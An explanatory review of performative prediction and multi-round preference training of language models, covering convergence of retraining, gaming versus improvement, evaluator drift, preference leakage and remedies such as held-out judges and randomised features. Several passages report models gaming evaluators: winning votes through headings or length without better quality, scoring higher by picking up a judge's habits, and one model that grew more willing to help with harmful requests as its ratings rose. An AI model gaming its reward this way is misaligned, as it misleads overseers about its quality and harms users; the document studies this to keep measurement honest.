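Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that change the data on which they are judged. One of their examples is a bank that charges more interest to applicants it considers risky, which makes those applicants more likely to default. The theory compares models by their performative risk:

risk(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

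Here θ is the model's parameters, ℓ is its prediction error on one example, and D(θ) is the data that results from using the model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model only has to be the best model for the data that results from its own use, so retraining on that data gives the same model.

The stable model and the optimal model can be different. In an example adapted from the paper's coin-tossing one, a group of applicants would default 70% of the time if the bank predicted a risk of 50%, and each further point of predicted risk raises the default rate by a quarter of a point through higher interest. The bank starts by predicting 50% and sees 70% default. It retrains and predicts 70%, but sees 75%, then predicts 75% and sees 76.25%. The predictions settle at the stable point of 76.7%, where they match the outcomes. But the bank's average squared error would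 be lower if it predicted 90% (0.170, compared with 0.179), because the extra interest would push defaults up to 80%, and more lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. Predicting 90% is optimal only for the bank's prediction score, and it is worse for the applicants.

Retraining is guaranteed to converge to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how strongly the data reacts to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data changes. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example this is 0.25, so three rounds are enough to get within half a point.

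If the data changes too much in response to the model, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 otherwise. The retrained predictions then alternate between 1 and 0 forever, like the headings that vanish and return. In a simulation with data on 18,357 borrowers, some of the borrowers' features changed in response to the bank's model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the borrowers responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly.

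Repeated retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close under certain conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which a stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. In one example, retraining converges to the model with the highest risk.

The convergence guarantee doesn't cover language models, whose loss lacks the required curvature. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining may still converge if any of the conditions fails, but isn't guaranteed to. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that retraining has converged with some neural networks. The theory also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same data, which isn't true if evaluators' standards change.

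If the list of winning behaviours stops changing, it may therefore just mean that retraining has settled. In the headings example, a model that puts headings on everything can be stable when 55% of its answers are good.

### Gaming and improvement

To raise the share of good answers, a developer needs to know which behaviours cause quality. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves a version of this for people who adapt to a decision rule. In its example, a software company favours job applicants with many contributions to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. This makes them better engineers if contributing builds skill, but only raises their scores if skilled people simply tend to contribute more.

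The paper defines the improvement that a rule f produces as

I(f) = average Y after people respond to f − average Y before

where Y is the quality that the company cares about. A positive result counts as improvement and anything else as gaming. By this definition, adding headings that leave the share of good answers at 55% is gaming, even though nobody intended to deceive the evaluator.

A rule can improve quality without directly rewarding a cause of it. A coding test can lead applicants to practise if practising is easier than cheating, even though the test itself doesn't make anyone a better engineer. The developer therefore also needs to know the easiest way to earn the reward. For a language model, adding a heading is usually easier than improving the reasoning.

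The proof shows that anyone who could always design a rule that produces improvement, or tell when none exists, could also work out which variables cause which. For example, suppose contributions and skill are known to be directly linked, and people can change only their contributions. If there is a rule that raises skill, contributions affect skill; otherwise, skill affects contributions. Repeating this test for every linked pair would reveal the direction of every cause, which generally can't be determined from observational data. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect.

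Miller and colleagues claim only that designing good incentives requires causal knowledge, which a company can get from experiments. Their theorem concerns people who choose how to respond, whereas a training algorithm changes a language model without the model having to choose anything. But the developer faces the same obstacle, because it can't learn whether headings cause quality by collecting more votes of the same kind.

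### Experiments with several rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of preference training on a language model with 410 million parameters, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human evaluators. In each round, they collected the 7-billion-parameter model's preferences between answers from the latest version of the language model, trained a much smaller reward model on those preferences, and optimised the language model again.

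Fresh comparisons reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. In the first round, quality collapsed once the language model had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it no longer did. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds. The best results came from training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds and restarting the language model from its original version each time. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier damage.

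Pooling the comparisons would also stop headings from disappearing and returning, because the old pairs still include answers without headings. But it would also preserve the original ambiguity about why headings won. Wolf and colleagues couldn't study this ambiguity because they used their simulated evaluator to define quality. The evaluator's preferences also stayed fixed, while people's might change.

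*CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) also found that updating the evaluator helps. It trained a system to suggest search queries that people would click on, using a model of people's clicks as the evaluator. Updating the click model every round raised the score on one task from 63.05 to 70.50, compared with 64.08 when the click model stayed fixed. The gains stopped after the third round. The score measures how well the suggestions attracted clicks, so it may not reflect how useful they were.

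Restarting also matters for traits unrelated to quality. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave small models traits such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained them to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's. When each round continued from the last, the trait often grew, sometimes to an extreme. The answers mostly stayed coherent, although in some runs the sentences became very short. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait mostly stopped growing. Training models simply to imitate the previous model's answers also rarely amplified a trait.

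Roe and colleagues assumed that evaluators would keep choosing the newest model, so their experiment doesn't show whether real users would. They also measured each trait with only 12 questions and acknowledge that results from small datasets may not apply to training at the leading companies.

*RSI Arena* comes closer to an actual second round with people. Ten AI agents each trained a model from the same base, and visitors voted on the results. Each agent then received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model and had three days to improve it. A second set of visitors judged the new models. These are the style coefficients from the two rounds, with 95% intervals:

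| Feature | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| Lists | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Bold | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) |
| Headers | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) |

Between the two lists, the coefficient for bold text could have fallen and the one for length risen even if visitors' preferences had not changed. The intervals are wide enough that chance could explain either change, and the visitors and their questions were different. The coefficients are also per standard deviation, so if the models had come to use similar amounts of bold text, its coefficient would shrink even if visitors valued each bold phrase as much as before.

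Eight of the ten models moved closer to a reference model in the style-adjusted ratings, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. The biggest gain, 172 points, was for a model whose median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Another model gained 98 points with almost no change in length. Benchmark scores hardly changed, and their changes had no clear relationship to the changes in ratings (correlation −0.19). One model that gained 68 points with voters also became much more likely to help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of this rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

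The second round therefore raised approval more clearly than it raised quality. The result doesn't show how much the votes contributed, because the agents could also use other data and no group trained for three more days without the votes.

### When the evaluators change too

Even a model that nobody retrains can get worse ratings over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of votes saying that both answers were bad averaged about 17% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. At that rate, an unchanged pair would get about ten more such votes per 100 after six months. But in 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

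The rise was similar when the researchers followed the same voters, whom they identified by network address, so it didn't come only from new people joining. It also remained after they controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. They couldn't read the prompts, so people may have been asking harder questions in ways the controls missed. Still, the most plausible explanation is that better models had raised people's expectations.

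If users' standards rise between two rounds of training, a developer who compares thumbs-up rates could mistake the change for a worse model. Direct comparisons between two answers seem safer, but their results can still shift if users' taste for a particular behaviour changes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed 1,996 people for a month. Models that behaved as though they wanted a relationship with the user were appealing at first, but the appeal faded, so short-term preferences of the kind used in training overestimated how much people would like this behaviour later.

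Exposure can also increase a preference. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time they shared them, though they chose straight after the conversation. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day study of 992 people by Google DeepMind, found that repeated exposure was a better explanation than personalisation for several changes in how people interacted with AI.

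People's general principles may be steadier. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the instructions they had written for an ideal AI about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own earlier answer, and someone can still want "clear answers" while growing tired of headings. None of these studies tracked people's taste for headings, citations or a confident tone as models came to use them more.

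Developers often train new models on answers written by older ones, and the language model used as a judge may be one of those older models or a relative. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself, from its ancestors or descendants, or from other models in the same family. A new version can then score higher because it has picked up the judge's habits, and an analysis of the verdicts will list those habits as winning behaviours.

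### Keeping the measurement informative

One tested remedy is to include some unchanged models in every round. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the drift in Arena's standards from other pairs of unchanged models, then subtracted it from each model's results. This reduced the average trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. *RSI Arena* similarly used one unchanged model to connect its two sets of votes. The method corrects for a change that affects all models equally, but not for a growing dislike of one model's habits.

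Developers can also hold out an evaluator, never training on its verdicts. In the rubric experiments, separate judges revealed declines that the training judge had missed. Given the results on preference leakage, the held-out judge should come from a different model family. It stops being independent once developers repeatedly use its verdicts to choose which version of the model to keep.

Limiting how much each update changes the model can prevent some of the damage. *SIPO* (2025) trained a video generator for ten rounds against one fixed reward model. The generator got steadily worse under a standard method, but stayed stable or improved slightly under a version that limited each update. However, the developer still can't tell from smaller updates whether the model is changing in the right direction.

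To keep learning about headings, the developer has to keep varying them. Suppose the model in the worked example uses headings on a random half of its answers, whatever their quality:

| Effect of headings on quality | Evaluator on ties | Headings win, first-round data | Headings win, random assignment | Good answers with and without headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flips a coin | 65% | 50% | 55% and 55% |
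| Raise it | Flips a coin | 65% | 65% | 70% and 40% |
| None | Favours headings | 88% | 75% | 55% and 55% |
| Raise it | Favours headings | 88% | 88% | 70% and 40% |

Assigning headings at random separates cases that looked identical in the first round, because careful answers are no longer more likely to have headings. The win rate still doesn't show whether headings win because they make answers more useful or because they suit evaluators' taste, so the developer also has to measure quality.

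Leaving headings off a random 10% of answers, rather than half, would make 18% of comparisons informative. With 1,000 votes, that is enough to measure a 65% win rate to within 7 points. If headings do help, some users will get worse answers during the experiment.

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes related methods for decision rules that people respond to, including one that uses ongoing experiments to identify causes and another that uses changes in the published rule as a natural experiment. Both are limited to regression problems. None of the multi-round studies of language models kept a behaviour varying at random from one round to the next, so the benefits and drawbacks of doing this in practice are unknown.
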